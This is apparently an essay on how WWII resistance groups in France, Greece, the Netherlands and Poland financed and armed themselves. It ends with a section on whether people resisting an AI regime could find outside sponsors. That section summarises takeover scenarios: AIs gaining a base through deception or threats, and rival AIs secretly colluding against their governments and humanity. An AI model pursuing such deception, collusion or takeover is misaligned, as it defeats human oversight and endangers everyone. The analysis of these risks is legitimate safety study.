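During the war, resisters needed money mostly for everyday expenses. A man who went into hiding lost his wages and often his ration card, so somebody had to pay for his room and for food at black-market prices. If the police arrested him, his family still needed money for food. Groups also had to pay couriers' fares, bribe guards and find paper and presses for illegal newspapers, and some bought weapons. After the war, the British offered guerrillas in Burma and Malaya money for their guns.

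Money was much easier to send than arms. The Allies allowed the Italian resistance up to 160 million lire a month, and SOE flew dollars to Poland. Dutch resisters, however, raised about 106 million guilders inside the country.

### Francs for F section and RF section

A member of F section's staff compiled these figures at the end of the war. They show what the section's agents in France received, in millions of francs:

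| Year | Sent by air | Borrowed in France | Sent through SOE's escape lines | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1941 | 10.0 | 0.1 | none | 10.1 |
| 1942 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 33.9 |
| 1943 | 40.6 | 31.8 | 6.7 | 79.4 |
| 1944 | 241.3 | 24.1 | 13.0 | 278.3 |
| **Total** | **316.9** | **62.6** | **21.8** | **401.7** |

(The total for 1943 is 0.3 million more than its parts, an error in the original.)

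The whole sum was worth about two million pounds, and friendly French businessmen lent nearly a sixth of it. Loans mattered most in 1943, when they provided two-fifths of the section's money. In 1944 aircraft brought six times as much cash as the year before, and the share from loans fell to 9 per cent. The lenders presumably expected Britain to repay them, so this money was local only in that it didn't have to be flown in.

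RF section, which worked with de Gaulle's staff, parachuted 1,346 million francs to its agents from England between November 1943 and July 1944, more than three times what F section's agents received in four years. SOE's base in Algiers sent another 71 million and lost 8.5 million in an air crash. None of the money from England was permanently lost, but the staff in London mislaid 25 million francs for some weeks before finding it under a sack of secret waste that was waiting for the incinerator.

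Most of this money went to support people inside France. A three-man Jedburgh team took only 200,000 francs, which proved ample. At that rate, all 93 teams would have needed less than 19 million francs, about four days of RF section's spending.

London was also sending money before it could send many weapons. Jean Moulin, de Gaulle's delegate in France, paid out nearly 70 million francs between mid-December 1942 and the end of May 1943. By the end of March 1943, aircraft had delivered only about 45 tons of stores to France since the start of the war.

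### Did Moulin's payments buy loyalty to de Gaulle?

Moulin divided the 70 million francs among dozens of resistance groups. French resisters argued fiercely about who should control such sums, and most of the money went to the movements most likely to side with de Gaulle. All the French notes that SOE supplied were genuine, although some of de Gaulle's opponents suspected the British or American treasury of printing francs to put him in power.

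The subsidies must have given Moulin some influence. A movement that had begun to pay full-time organisers and support prisoners' families could not easily give up its monthly money, so quarrelling with the man who brought it was risky. But if Moulin chose groups that already leaned towards de Gaulle, their later loyalty does not show that the money won them over. De Gaulle could also offer them recognition by the Allies and a place in a future French government.

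British aid did not make Mihailović obedient, though he received very little of it. Moulin's money probably helped hold together a coalition that many of its members already wanted, and gave them a financial reason to stay.

### Gold sovereigns in Greece

In Greece the British paid the guerrillas in sovereigns, gold coins weighing about eight grams each, because paper money was losing value too quickly to be much use. *Britain and the Greek economic crisis, 1944-1947* (Lykogiannis, 1999) describes rampant hyperinflation by the time of the liberation. *Greek Inflation*, a press report from November 1944, gives an exchange rate of 20 trillion drachmas to the pound and a price of 180 million drachmas for the daily bread ration in Athens. At those figures, a pound would have bought more than 100,000 rations, so either the newspaper made a mistake or the price of rationed bread had fallen far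 behind the exchange rate.

Many Greeks already trusted gold sovereigns. *Greece and Gold During World War II* (2011), a blog post, quotes a soap manufacturer from Salonica whose family changed all its money into sovereigns before the Germans invaded. They hid at least 3,000 behind four door frames. The Germans took over the family's factory, and he believed the family would have starved without the gold. His grandfather had kept his savings in drachmas, which became worthless.

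It is uncertain how many sovereigns SOE sent. History Commons describes a British file on a contingency reserve of them in Greece. Even a large payroll would have been easy to carry. If each of the 25,000 or so fighters in ELAS and EDES had cost one sovereign a month, each month's coins would have weighed about 200 kilos, roughly as much as two arms containers.

The hyperinflation came mainly from printing drachmas to pay for the occupation, not from British gold, though the gold may have raised prices in the mountains. Missions brought gold but no extra wheat, so the guerrillas could outbid poorer villagers for the existing supply. As more people did business in sovereigns, demand for drachmas fell, which would also have lowered the drachma's value. The effect of SOE's coins is hard to separate, however, because the Germans were selling gold in Athens to steady the drachma.

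The sovereigns had a limited effect on the bands' allegiance. ELAS accepted the gold and still attacked EDES. Zervas stayed on Britain's side, but he needed its weapons as well as its gold. The gold probably did more for the bands' relations with villagers, since a band that could buy food had less reason to seize it.

### How Van Hall borrowed money

The Dutch National Support Fund (Nationaal Steunfonds, NSF) grew out of a fund for sailors' families. About 18,000 Dutch sailors were at sea when Germany invaded, and they went on working for the Allies. In April 1941 the Germans told the shipping companies to stop paying wages to these men's families. According to TracesOfWar's *Walraven van Hall*, the Dutch government in London offered that month to guarantee loans to support the families. The companies kept paying, but the Germans forced them to cut the payments in October and again in February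 1942.

Local committees collected money for the families and joined early in 1942 to form the Zeemanspot, or Seamen's Fund. One of its leaders was Walraven van Hall, a banker and stockbroker who had been a merchant navy officer until his eyesight failed. He had begun by asking acquaintances at the stock exchange for gifts of perhaps ten guilders. The fund eventually supported about 6,400 families, more than gifts could cover, so he and his brother Gijs, also a banker, began to borrow.

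Sympathetic tax inspectors told the brothers who was rich enough to lend. Each lender received a worthless old security, such as a share in a bankrupt company, marked with the amount of the loan in code. The number was in thousands, so a lender whose security read "100x" beside the name of an oil company could claim 100,000 guilders after the war. Gijs kept a list of the securities, which did not reveal who held them. Other leaders of the fund thought it too dangerous to keep anything on paper, but they adopted the system after the brothers had borrowed 500,000 guilders in 1942.

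In March 1943 the Germans cancelled all 500- and 1,000-guilder notes. Anyone who could show that his notes came from a legal source had until the end of the month to exchange them. The fund held many of these notes but could not explain where they came from. Each brother took a hundred 1,000-guilder notes to firms and individuals who could plausibly claim them as their own. This worked so well that the brothers asked other people to lend the fund their large notes, and friendly tax officials helped to exchange these too. The scheme brought in 784,000 guilders in two weeks and eventually 5.4 million. Some lenders probably had notes they could not explain either, so they risked little by handing them over.

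That June the brothers set up a second fund for everyone else who needed help, including Jews and former soldiers in hiding. They called it the Landlubbers' Fund and later renamed it the NSF. Ten of the twelve banks they asked for help lent 200,000 guilders each.

### The fraud at the central bank

The NSF's costs rose sharply in September 1944. On the 17th, the day of the Allied landings at Arnhem, the exiled government ordered a railway strike. More than 30,000 people stopped work, according to Barnouw, Mulder and Veenendaal's *De Nederlandse Spoorwegen in oorlogstijd 1939-1945*. The railway company had set aside money for the first weeks, but the Allied attack failed, and the strikers north of the great rivers had to stay in hiding through the winter. Supporting them cost the fund more than five million guilders a month.

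Eight banks first helped the NSF by each asking the central bank for an extra 500,000 guilders a month and passing the money to the fund. They claimed to need larger cash reserves, in one case because a bomb might block the central bank's vault. The fund received eight million guilders in two months before the central bank, whose president was a Dutch Nazi, became suspicious and refused to pay any more.

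Gijs van Hall then remembered the Swedish financier Ivar Kreuger, who had used forged government bonds in a huge fraud. The central bank's vault contained a large stock of treasury paper, which the Dutch state had issued in return for short-term loans. The brothers planned to steal it as follows:

1. The resistance's forgery office and friendly printers made copies. This was difficult because the real paper contained coloured fibres.
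2. Cornelis Ritter, the bank's chief cashier, went to the vault fifteen times, took out genuine paper and left forgeries in its place.
3. The Kas-Associatie, an Amsterdam bank, exchanged the genuine paper for notes of its own, which the fund could trade more freely.
4. Other banks paid cash for these notes. The Germans had limited withdrawals to 100 guilders a week except for wages and similar payments. The director of a fund for workers from idle factories therefore helped to make the withdrawals look like redundancy pay.

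The brothers didn't sell the forgeries directly because they thought that was too likely to be discovered. They also worried that false securities would still be circulating after the war and harm the Dutch economy. The copies in the vault only had to look right to someone checking the stock.

The fraud produced 51 million guilders. Some accounts give 106 million, but that is roughly what the fund raised from all sources. The fund spent 83.8 million during the occupation and had 22.5 million left at the end.

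### Whom the money supported

By the last year of the war the fund was supporting an estimated 150,000 people. It also paid for illegal newspapers, spies and sabotage groups. According to Yad Vashem's *Hall van Walraven*, the fund helped about 8,000 Jews during the second half of the war. A separate branch with its own board handled most of that work, so that the rest of the organisation would not be exposed if the branch was discovered. The railway strikers were probably the largest expense. At five million guilders a month, seven months of strike pay would have taken about two-fifths of the fund's total spending.

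An application for help looked like an accident insurance claim. The leaders passed the money to 23 district heads, who passed it to local heads, who gave it to the people who delivered it, many of them young women on bicycles. Each worker knew only a few others. The Germans arrested Van Hall in January 1945 after a betrayal and shot him on 12 February, but a bank employee took over his work and the payments continued.

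*Het Nationaal Steunfonds* (Sanders, 2026), a new edition of a history first published in 1960, reports that the fund had nearly 2,000 workers and lost 84 of them. Piet Sanders based the book largely on interviews with the fund's leaders, and the fund had given money to the institute that commissioned the book. That may have made him kinder to the leaders, but he also had to explain to the Dutch state where the state's money had gone.

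### How much depended on London's guarantee

The NSF did not need the RAF to deliver its money, so bad weather could not delay the funds and the Germans could not intercept them at a dropping ground. The NSF grew quickly in 1943, while the Germans controlled SOE's radios in the Netherlands.

The fund did need someone else to repay its lenders, because it gave its money away and earned nothing. Lenders could expect almost nothing back without the government's guarantee, which promised repayment if the Allies won. The guarantee must have mattered even more to bankers, who were lending their customers' money. Joods Monument's *Nationaal Steun Fonds* confirms that the government in London guaranteed the bank loans.

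In his foreword to the new edition of Sanders, the historian Ralf Futselaar writes that the fund operated fairly independently and that the government approved some of its work only afterwards. London therefore did not direct it closely, but Van Hall and his lenders could risk acting without prior approval because they expected the government to return and honour what they had done. Schaap, in *Walraven van Hall*, describes their insistence on being able to account for every sum, which would have mattered much less if nobody was going to settle the debts.

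Dutch people also gave money without any such promise. The circle around the pre-war Social Democratic party raised about 400,000 guilders, a Protestant party collected more than 150,000 for journalists who refused to write for the controlled press, and people in Leiden raised over 60,000 for the families of professors who had lost their posts. These collections together came to less than 1 per cent of what the NSF spent. That total leaves out many private gifts, and in Friesland a local network of tax officials, clergymen and others supported people in hiding with little help from the NSF. But gifts alone probably could not have paid 30,000 railway workers for a whole winter.

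The forged treasury paper, which supplied almost half of the fund's money, depended less directly on the guarantee. Ritter could have emptied the vault without a promise from London, and no private lender risked losing his savings. But Ritter and the other bankers were committing crimes that would normally have sent them to prison for years, so they needed a post-war government that would treat the theft as resistance.

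The NSF therefore relied on outside help, though it did not need foreign cash. Without the guarantee, it would probably have survived as a much smaller charity, at least until the fraud of 1944. The guarantee required no aircraft or gold from Britain and the United States, but it had value only because their armies were likely to bring the Dutch government home.

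## Poland, Denmark and others: resistance armed with captured, bought and homemade weapons

The Dutch resistance raised most of its money at home, though its lenders counted on an Allied victory. Weapons were harder to find than money in an occupied country. The Home Army, the main Polish resistance force, had to look for them inside Poland because it was more than a thousand kilometres from any friendly territory. It took orders from the Polish government in exile in London and planned a national uprising for when German power began to collapse.

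The Home Army had about 100,000 members when it took that name in February 1942 and about 200,000 a year later. By February 1944 it had more than 300,000, according to Łaszczyński's *Armia Krajowa*. Estimates for the summer of 1944 range from 200,000 to 600,000, with most close to 400,000. Most members served part-time and lived at home under their own names while they waited for the rising, so they did not all need a gun at once.

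### Weapons buried in 1939

When Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in September 1939, Polish soldiers hid or buried many of their weapons. Lesiakowski (2023), in *Zrzuty broni dla AK jako przedmiot zainteresowania operacyjnego aparatu bezpieczeństwa w Polsce*, considers these the Home Army's most important source of arms. In the Lublin district they made up half of everything it had. In February 1942 the commander, General Stefan Rowecki, reported these hidden stocks:

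| Weapon | Number |
|---|---:|
| Rifles | 31,391 |
| Pistols | 6,492 |
| Light machine guns | 1,097 |
| Heavy machine guns | 795 |
| **Total** | **39,775** |

He also listed 28 anti-tank guns, 25 anti-tank rifles and about 40,000 grenades. On paper, there were enough guns for two in every five members. But the soldiers had hidden the weapons in a hurry, often by burying them, and by 1944 only about 30 per cent of them worked. That would be roughly 12,000 guns for a force that had grown to three or four times its 1942 size.

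The Home Army also bought guns from German soldiers and from the Romanians, Italians, Hungarians and Slovaks serving beside them. Stolarski adds in *Produkcja uzbrojenia i materiałów wybuchowych przez Armię Krajową w latach 1939–1945* that the Home Army did business with thieves who specialised in robbing trains, and that Polish workers stole weapons from German factories. Home Army members captured other weapons by raiding trains and guard posts and by disarming single German soldiers in the street. There seems to be no reliable national total for weapons bought or captured.

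In 1944 the Polish Home Army had enough weapons for only about 32,000 soldiers, or 8 per cent of its 400,000 members. That February it had nearly 9,000 platoons. A platoon at full strength had 35 to 50 people, but on average each could arm fewer than four. When the Warsaw rising began on 1 August, about a sixth of the fighters there had weapons.

### The underground workshops

The Home Army's workshops had a large and fairly formal organisation. The main production department, under an engineer named Witold Gokieli, employed 177 people and paid for manufacture and repairs across the country. A separate section with 48 people supplied the sabotage units, and a research bureau of about 30 tested equipment. Łaszczyński counts 36 sites, including foundries, laboratories and mechanical workshops. Estimates of what they produced differ:

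| Product | Stolarski | Modrzewski | Łaszczyński |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sub-machine guns | about 1,700 | over 2,500 | 750–1,000 |
| Hand grenades | about 400,000 | about 400,000 | 350,000 |
| Flamethrowers | about 900 | about 800 | 400 |
| Explosives (tonnes) | about 69 | at least 70 | 70 |

The middle column comes from Modrzewski's *Służba uzbrojenia w konspiracji i w Powstaniu Warszawskim* (2014). Modrzewski fought in the Warsaw rising and writes with great admiration for the people who made the weapons. His total for sub-machine guns may be too high, especially as he counts only about 100 of one Polish design where Stolarski counts 700. Even 2,500 would have armed fewer than one member in a hundred, so the difference matters little for the supply of guns. Grenade production was much more successful, at about one per member.

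Many workshops operated inside legal businesses. Józef Majchrzak, part-owner of a Warsaw engineering firm with 40 employees, used the firm to make about 1,000 magazines for sub-machine guns. Workers also made parts in factories the Germans had requisitioned and in some plants in Germany, including Zeiss in Jena. The underground arms industry therefore depended on the German war economy for machines and materials.

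The Home Army's weapons workshops were vulnerable to shortages and German discovery. In the summer of 1943 they ran out of an essential material for explosives, which the Germans had stopped shops from selling. Home Army men dressed as German soldiers went to a factory in Częstochowa with a forged order and drove away with 20 tonnes of it. In April 1944 the Germans discovered one of the Warsaw explosives workshops, and its staff died after a fight lasting several hours. Some of the workshops' output never reached a fighter. In 1964, builders renovating a Warsaw flat found 29 grenades under the floor.

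If the workshops made about 2,000 sub-machine guns and 12,000 of the weapons from 1939 still worked, about 18,000 of the Home Army's 32,000 armed soldiers must have carried guns that were bought, captured or airdropped. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different counts and some of the homemade guns were lost. But it fits the Lublin figure fairly well, since the 1939 stocks make up a little under two-fifths of the total.

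### Why so little came by air

Rowecki's early requests to London were modest. In March 1941 he asked for 100 pistols, 50 sub-machine guns, 200 incendiary grenades and 30 sets of sabotage equipment, which a few aircraft could have carried.

Aircraft set out for Poland 858 times between 1941 and 1944 and completed 483 of those flights, according to *Cichociemni Wywalcz wolnosc lub zgin*, published by Poland's Institute of National Remembrance. They carried about 670 tons of stores, of which the Home Army received 443. Przystanek Historia's *Akcje Special Operations Executive na terenie okupowanej Polski* gives a figure of only about 300 tons. Even 443 tons is less than a twentieth of what France received, and little more than a kilo for each member of the Home Army. Lesiakowski mentions one writer's estimate that all the aid would have fitted into a single goods train.

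Distance was the main obstacle at first. Bednarek (2025), in *Zrzuty Lotnicze na terenie Lwowskiego Obszaru Armii Krajowej w relacjach i wspomnieniach*, notes that early in the war no available aircraft could reach Lwów, in the south-east, from France or Britain. Crews had to cross German-held territory and return before daylight, so the long flight from Britain was possible only between late August and mid-April. Flights from Italy, which began around the end of 1943, were possible almost all year.

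Flights to Poland were also dangerous. Polish Heritage Society UK's *The Polish Section of S.O.E. and Poland's 'Silent and Unseen' 1940-1945* (2017) reports that 70 aircraft were lost, or one for every 12 that set out. The American Carpetbaggers, who flew mostly to France, lost 21, about one for every 136 sorties. The Polish figure probably overstates the risk of an ordinary drop, because it includes the flights to Warsaw during the rising, when crews had to fly low over a battle.

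Distance was not the only reason Poland received few supplies. Allied commanders gave it a low priority, and Stalin, who wanted a communist government there, long refused to let supply aircraft land on Soviet territory. Britain and America were also reluctant to offend him by building up an army loyal to the Polish government in London. In the first nine months of 1944, the OSS packing station at Area H supplied 3,055 tons for France and 119 for Poland, according to ARSOF History. It packed 1,084 containers for a single American drop to Warsaw that September, but by then the rising was about seven weeks old.

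The Poles could have received more airdrops, and in the province of Łódź they clearly did not lack reception committees. After the war, Poland's communist security service spent years looking for the old dropping grounds because it feared that the West might arm a new underground in the same way. It initially found 32 in the province, of which only 12 had ever received a drop.

The drops also had little to do with the Home Army's growth, since very many people joined without any prospect of getting a British gun. By the end of April 1943, the Home Army already had some 200,000 members, but aircraft had completed only about 50 flights to Poland. Nearly half of all the successful flights came after the Warsaw rising began.

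Some supplies, such as plastic explosive and the PIAT, a British anti-tank weapon, could come only from outside. The drops also raised morale. Lesiakowski quotes a former resister who called them "contact with freedom". But the weapons often went into storage for the national rising, and the men who had collected them resented it.

### Dollars from London

Aircraft also brought the Home Army more than 35 million dollars in notes and gold, over 20 million German marks and about 41 million occupation zlotys forged by the Allies, according to Platek's *Cichociemni bron i pieniadze* (Przystanek Historia). Some of the early forgeries were so poor that the underground had trouble spending them. The money came from British and American credits to the Polish government, according to the same article.

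Parachutists carried much of the cash in waterproof belts under their clothes. A belt held 40,000 dollars on average, and some men wore several. Lesiakowski puts the total at 227 million dollars in notes, far above the figure of 35 million, but this is hard to believe. About 350 agents and couriers went to Poland by air, so each would have had to carry some 650,000 dollars, or about 16 belts. A total of 35 million would mean an average of two or three belts each. Some of the cash may have travelled separately, but not enough to make the larger figure likely.

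Platek estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of the money was lost, either on the way or when the Germans found a hiding place. About a third of the supplies sent by air never reached the Home Army. Sending cash was therefore more efficient, and Platek considers the drops the main source of money for the whole Polish underground.

This makes the Home Army less self-sufficient than its list of weapons suggests. Someone who bought a pistol from a German soldier in Warsaw, for example, may well have paid in American dollars. SOE and the Polish general staff also sent 316 trained soldiers to Poland by air, known as the Silent and Unseen, some of whom worked in communications and weapons manufacture.

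### The Warsaw Ghetto

In April 1943, when the Germans came to deport the last Jews from the Warsaw Ghetto, two Jewish organisations fought back with very few weapons. The Jewish Combat Organisation had mostly pistols, grenades and petrol bombs. The smaller Jewish Military Union seems to have been better armed. One list of weapons it received from the Home Army includes 6 machine guns, 21 sub-machine guns, 30 rifles, 50 pistols and more than 400 grenades. Historians have questioned some of the post-war accounts of this group, so the list may be exaggerated.

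Even if that figure is right, 107 guns were about 0.3 per cent of the hidden firearms Rowecki had reported the year before. The Home Army was short of working weapons and was saving them for its own rising, but shortage alone does not explain so small a share. Attitudes to Jews varied greatly between its units, and some members were hostile. Others trained the ghetto fighters or attacked German posts outside the walls to help them.

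For the people in the ghetto, the Home Army was itself an outside sponsor. They could buy a few guns on the black market, but nearly all their weapons had to come through the wall from the Home Army, which had other plans for them. They still fought for about four weeks, though few expected to survive. The lack of weapons did not weaken their will to resist, but it severely limited the harm they could do to the Germans.

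### The factory at Užice

For two months in 1941, the Yugoslav Partisans had a much better source of weapons in the arms and ammunition factory at Užice, a town in western Serbia. They took over the town in late September and put the factory's workers back on the job. The usual Yugoslav figures for its output are about 16,500 rifles and 2.7 million rounds. These may be too high, because the post-war communist government had good reason to celebrate the factory. If they are roughly right, the factory made about 160 rounds per rifle, almost the same as SOE packed with the rifles in its standard load.

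No secret workshop in Poland came close to the Partisans' factory in Užice. Because the Partisans controlled the town, they could use heavy machinery openly, with electricity and trained staff. But they also had to defend the town, and rifles were not enough. An explosion in the factory's underground workshops killed many people in November, and at the end of the month German troops with tanks and artillery retook Užice. The Partisans carried away what they could and retreated.

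The Partisans at Užice came closest to self-sufficiency in weapons, since they had no significant foreign sponsor at the time. But Yugoslavia had built and equipped the arms factory there before the war, and the Partisans could take the town only because the Germans had sent most of their best troops to Russia. The Partisans lost the factory once the Germans decided to bring in more troops.

### Arms from defeated armies

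The Italian surrender of September 1943 gave guerrillas in the Balkans more weapons in a few weeks than Allied aircraft had brought them in two years. If Tito's Partisans got only 5,000 guns from each of six divisions, about half of what a full-strength division might have had, they gained 30,000 guns, as many as some 400 successful flights would have delivered with SOE's standard load. In October, as the British embargo began, ELAS disarmed the Pinerolo division in Greece, although the division's commander had agreed to fight beside the guerrillas.

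The divisions also had artillery, mortars and vehicles, which few resistance movements ever obtained. But Italian rifles needed Italian ammunition and could not fire captured German cartridges, so a movement armed this way could fight well for a time and then struggle to replace the ammunition it had used.

Italy surrendered because British and American armies had conquered Sicily and were about to land on the mainland. The guerrillas had helped to wear down the Italian garrisons, but neither movement had forced the surrender. By bringing it about, the Allies did far more to arm ELAS in September 1943 than they had intended.

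In 1940, the armistice allowed Vichy only a small army, so French officers in a secret army service hid tens of thousands of the defeated army's small arms, with some mortars and field guns, in the unoccupied south. They meant the weapons for a French army that would one day return to the war. When German troops occupied the south in November 1942, Vichy's army did not fight, and the Germans found or received most of the stocks. Some officers passed on what they had kept, but the maquis of 1944 still depended on parachuted guns.

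Poles kept more of their hidden arms out of German hands than the French did, perhaps because the people who had buried them joined the resistance straight away. In France the hidden weapons were held by officers who were mostly waiting for orders from Vichy, and resisters could use them only if those officers were willing to hand them over.

### Radios made in Denmark, Poland and elsewhere

Denmark received very few weapons before the last winter of the war. Area H had supplied it with 9 tons by the end of September 1944. Danish saboteurs stole explosives and guns, and in June 1944 one group took weapons from a Copenhagen arms factory and then blew it up.

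The Danes built better radios than the ones SOE sent them. Lorens Arne Duus Hansen, an engineer at the radio manufacturer Bang & Olufsen, thought SOE's sets were too heavy and badly suited to Danish conditions. He designed his own, small enough to pass for a telephone directory, and SOE's operators in Denmark came to rely on it. Denmark had a modern radio industry, and the Germans let much of it keep operating, so he could get parts and skilled help that resisters in Burma or Malaya could not have found.

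In 1939 the Polish general staff ordered a small clandestine transmitter and receiver from a Warsaw company, according to *From the Archives* (2007). After Poland's defeat, some of the engineers reached Britain and built sets there for agents in several countries. The radios were Polish designs, but the engineers depended on Britain for refuge and materials.

Other engineers worked in Poland itself. Modrzewski credits the underground workshops with 140 transmitters, about 700 receivers and 56 complete stations of one type, while Łaszczyński gives 200 transmitters and 1,500 receivers. Lesiakowski, however, writes that the Home Army could get radio equipment only from airdrops. They may be writing about different kinds of equipment. A simple receiver was enough to hear the BBC, and a weak transmitter could link two districts, but a reliable connection with London was much harder to achieve.

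The Dutch resistance group Orde Dienst built simple transmitters for its network inside the Netherlands and kept its scarce British and American sets for contact with London, according to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of secret communications. The group's own transmitter design was unstable, and its engineers had to change it several times. Somebody in Oslo was building a clandestine short-wave set by 1943 or 1944, according to Radiomuseum's *OLGA (Rel. 2) Portable "spy" TX/RX set*.

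Local engineers could therefore replace SOE's radio sets, at least in countries with a radio industry, but even a set as valuable as Duus Hansen's depended on a station in England to answer it. Gregory points out that SOE's agents would have been isolated without that station.

Poles also gathered intelligence with little foreign equipment. According to a 1945 report cited by Polish Heritage Society UK, 22,047 of the 45,770 reports that British intelligence received during the war, or 48 per cent, came from Polish sources. But in 1944 the Poles needed an Allied aircraft to land in Poland and collect parts of a German V-2 rocket.

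### Ammunition and heavy weapons

The Home Army did a great deal of damage without many guns. By its own count, its members damaged 6,930 locomotives, derailed 732 trains and put faults into 92,000 artillery shells between January 1941 and June 1944. Nobody outside the movement could check these totals, but it had the resources for this kind of sabotage. A worker in a shell factory already had the access and tools needed to make shells faulty. Even assassinations needed only a few pistols, some information and people willing to take the risk.

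Longer fighting used up ammunition, and the workshops never made complete cartridges in any useful number. Polish workers instead smuggled parts out of German ammunition factories at Skarżysko-Kamienna and Częstochowa, and secret workshops assembled them into about half a million rounds. Shared among 32,000 armed soldiers, that is 16 rounds each, compared with about 310 for each guerrilla in SOE's Force 136 in Burma.

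The Home Army also had ammunition from 1939, from the Germans and from drops, but each source was either running out or controlled by someone else. In July 1944 one group tried to make the missing parts itself and assembled about 100 cartridges for testing, but it was too late to send any to Warsaw.

More than 100,000 Home Army soldiers took part in Operation Tempest, a series of risings in 1944 that aimed to take over towns before the Soviet army arrived. Perhaps a third of them had light weapons, and they had almost no artillery. In dozens of places they helped drive out German troops who were already retreating from the Soviet army, but they could not then prevent Soviet forces from disarming and arresting them.

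In Warsaw the Germans had time to bring up tanks, guns and aircraft. The insurgents captured a few armoured vehicles, built one of their own on a lorry chassis and improvised mortars. Engineers recovered explosives from unexploded German bombs and shells. When Soviet aircraft finally dropped some ammunition, it was so badly packed that the insurgents had to set up three workshops to repair it. They held out for 63 days, far longer than their commanders had planned for, and surrendered on 2 October.

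## Whether people resisting an AI regime could have an outside sponsor

The Home Army found most of its weapons inside Poland, but it planned its rising for a time when other countries' armies were defeating Germany. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) describe futures in which no such armies would be left. An AI regime here means a government in which AI systems, or a few people commanding them, hold power that the population cannot take from them.

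That definition leaves open whether somebody else could remove it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a more final condition, which it calls permanent human disempowerment. In that condition, humanity has lost its influence over the long-term future and every realistic means of regaining it, even if people are still alive and prosperous. People living under an AI regime would not yet be in that condition if a foreign power had a realistic chance of helping them win.

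### Karnofsky's argument

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat the whole of humanity if they tried. He leaves aside why they might try. (Clearer Thinking reports that he now works at the AI company Anthropic, on preparing for highly advanced systems.)

Karnofsky thinks the AIs could win without being cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. In his example, training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is the same as running about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

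People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would first need what Karnofsky calls a headquarters, where they could safely run computers and factories. They might use promises, deception or threats to get people to buy the property for them. Karnofsky compares the AIs to people preparing a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance to win together.

The AIs in this story start out as the resistance and, like SOE's agents, need local helpers and a base their enemy can't reach. Karnofsky doesn't mention wartime resistance, so this comparison is an inference. He also doesn't discuss who might supply human resisters once the AIs had won.

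### What other writers say about resistance

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several scenarios in which nearly everyone dies. In one, robots gradually take over work and politics, solar panels replace farms, and people go hungry. Some revolt, but the machines outnumber them and quickly kill them. In another, two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of humanity, but more than a few per cent, accepts them as its new government. A world war follows, and the people on the AIs' side win.

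Neither story includes an outside sponsor or a wartime precedent. Their absence is only weak evidence that outside help would fail, because Critch and Tsimerman deliberately left out ways of preventing the disasters they describe.

The large number of collaborators is plausible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some people already favour letting AIs succeed humanity, and that in 2015 somebody tried to found a religion devoted to an AI god. *More thoughts on the human AGI war*, a forum post, endorses the argument that people would be unlikely to unite, because an AI would move too slowly and secretly to raise a general alarm. Wartime experience supports this, since resistance groups within both Greece and Yugoslavia fought each other even though they could all see who had invaded.

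*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers the Chilean coup of 1973 as a historical precedent for suddenly losing control of AI. Chile's own armed forces carried out that coup, and an AI regime would probably be running on computers that people had built and paid for, so the coup may be a better guide than a foreign invasion to how such a regime would begin. It is less useful for judging whether outsiders could help afterwards.

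Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds that very little research covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. His framework is for incidents that people can still manage. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, count a stable global totalitarian regime as a grand challenge even if a successful revolution remains possible but very unlikely. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) predicts that resistance to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be useless. But it also argues that such a system would have no strong reason to attack people.

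### If the regime covered the whole world

The experience of SOE and OSS suggests an argument against the possibility of a sponsor:

1. Both services worked from territory that the occupiers did not control. Their factories, airfields, schools and main radio stations were there.
2. Resisters could do a good deal without that territory, but they could not get weapons and ammunition in bulk, or expect an army to come and finish the war.
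3. A worldwide regime would control all the territory, so nobody could run such a base.
4. Resisters would have only what they could find, make or steal under the regime.

OSS needed only a few hundred people to run Area H, its supply-packing station in England, but they relied on American factories to make the weapons and on Allied forces to keep the Germans out. A hidden camp under a worldwide regime would have no such industry or protection.

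The lack of any free territory would also hurt resisters who needed few foreign weapons. Even the Dutch bankers who lent to the resistance and the guerrillas who held out in Malaya relied on the Allies to win the war.

The third step, that a regime could control the whole world, is the most doubtful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes sharp disagreement about it. According to the dominance doctrine, the first country or company with sufficiently advanced AI could disarm all its rivals with little loss to itself and forcibly stop their AI programmes. No rival would then be left to sponsor a resistance. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work but give nobody such a military advantage. If that is right, an AI regime would have foreign enemies, as Germany and Japan did, and the comparison with wartime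 resistance would be much closer.

Even under the dominance doctrine, it is not clear that a state that won the AI race could keep its own country stable, according to Amadori and colleagues. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not show that the other steps would follow. An AI that could seize one country, for example, might not be able to hold all the others.

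### A rival state or another AI as sponsor

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast with two endings, comes closest to describing an outside sponsor. In the more hopeful ending, an American company builds a superintelligence called Safer-4 that obeys its makers. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is secretly pursuing its own goals. Without its government's knowledge, DeepCent-2 offers to let Safer-4 overthrow that government in return for an extra few per cent of the resources in space.

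Around 2030 pro-democracy protests spread across China. The government's AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. A bloodless coup, assisted by drones and planned for years by the two superintelligences, leads to elections.

As in occupied Europe, a foreign power helps people bring down a regime for its own reasons. Countries later join a world government that the United States obviously controls. Wartime resisters had some influence over their sponsors, since Tito could refuse British requests and Brault could argue the maquis's case to Churchill. The Chinese protesters have much less, because the AIs have agreed the terms before the protests begin.

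In the other ending, the rival AI makes things worse. The leading American and Chinese systems both have goals their makers did not intend, and they agree to support each other against humans. They persuade their governments to replace them with a single successor, which later kills nearly everyone. Drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

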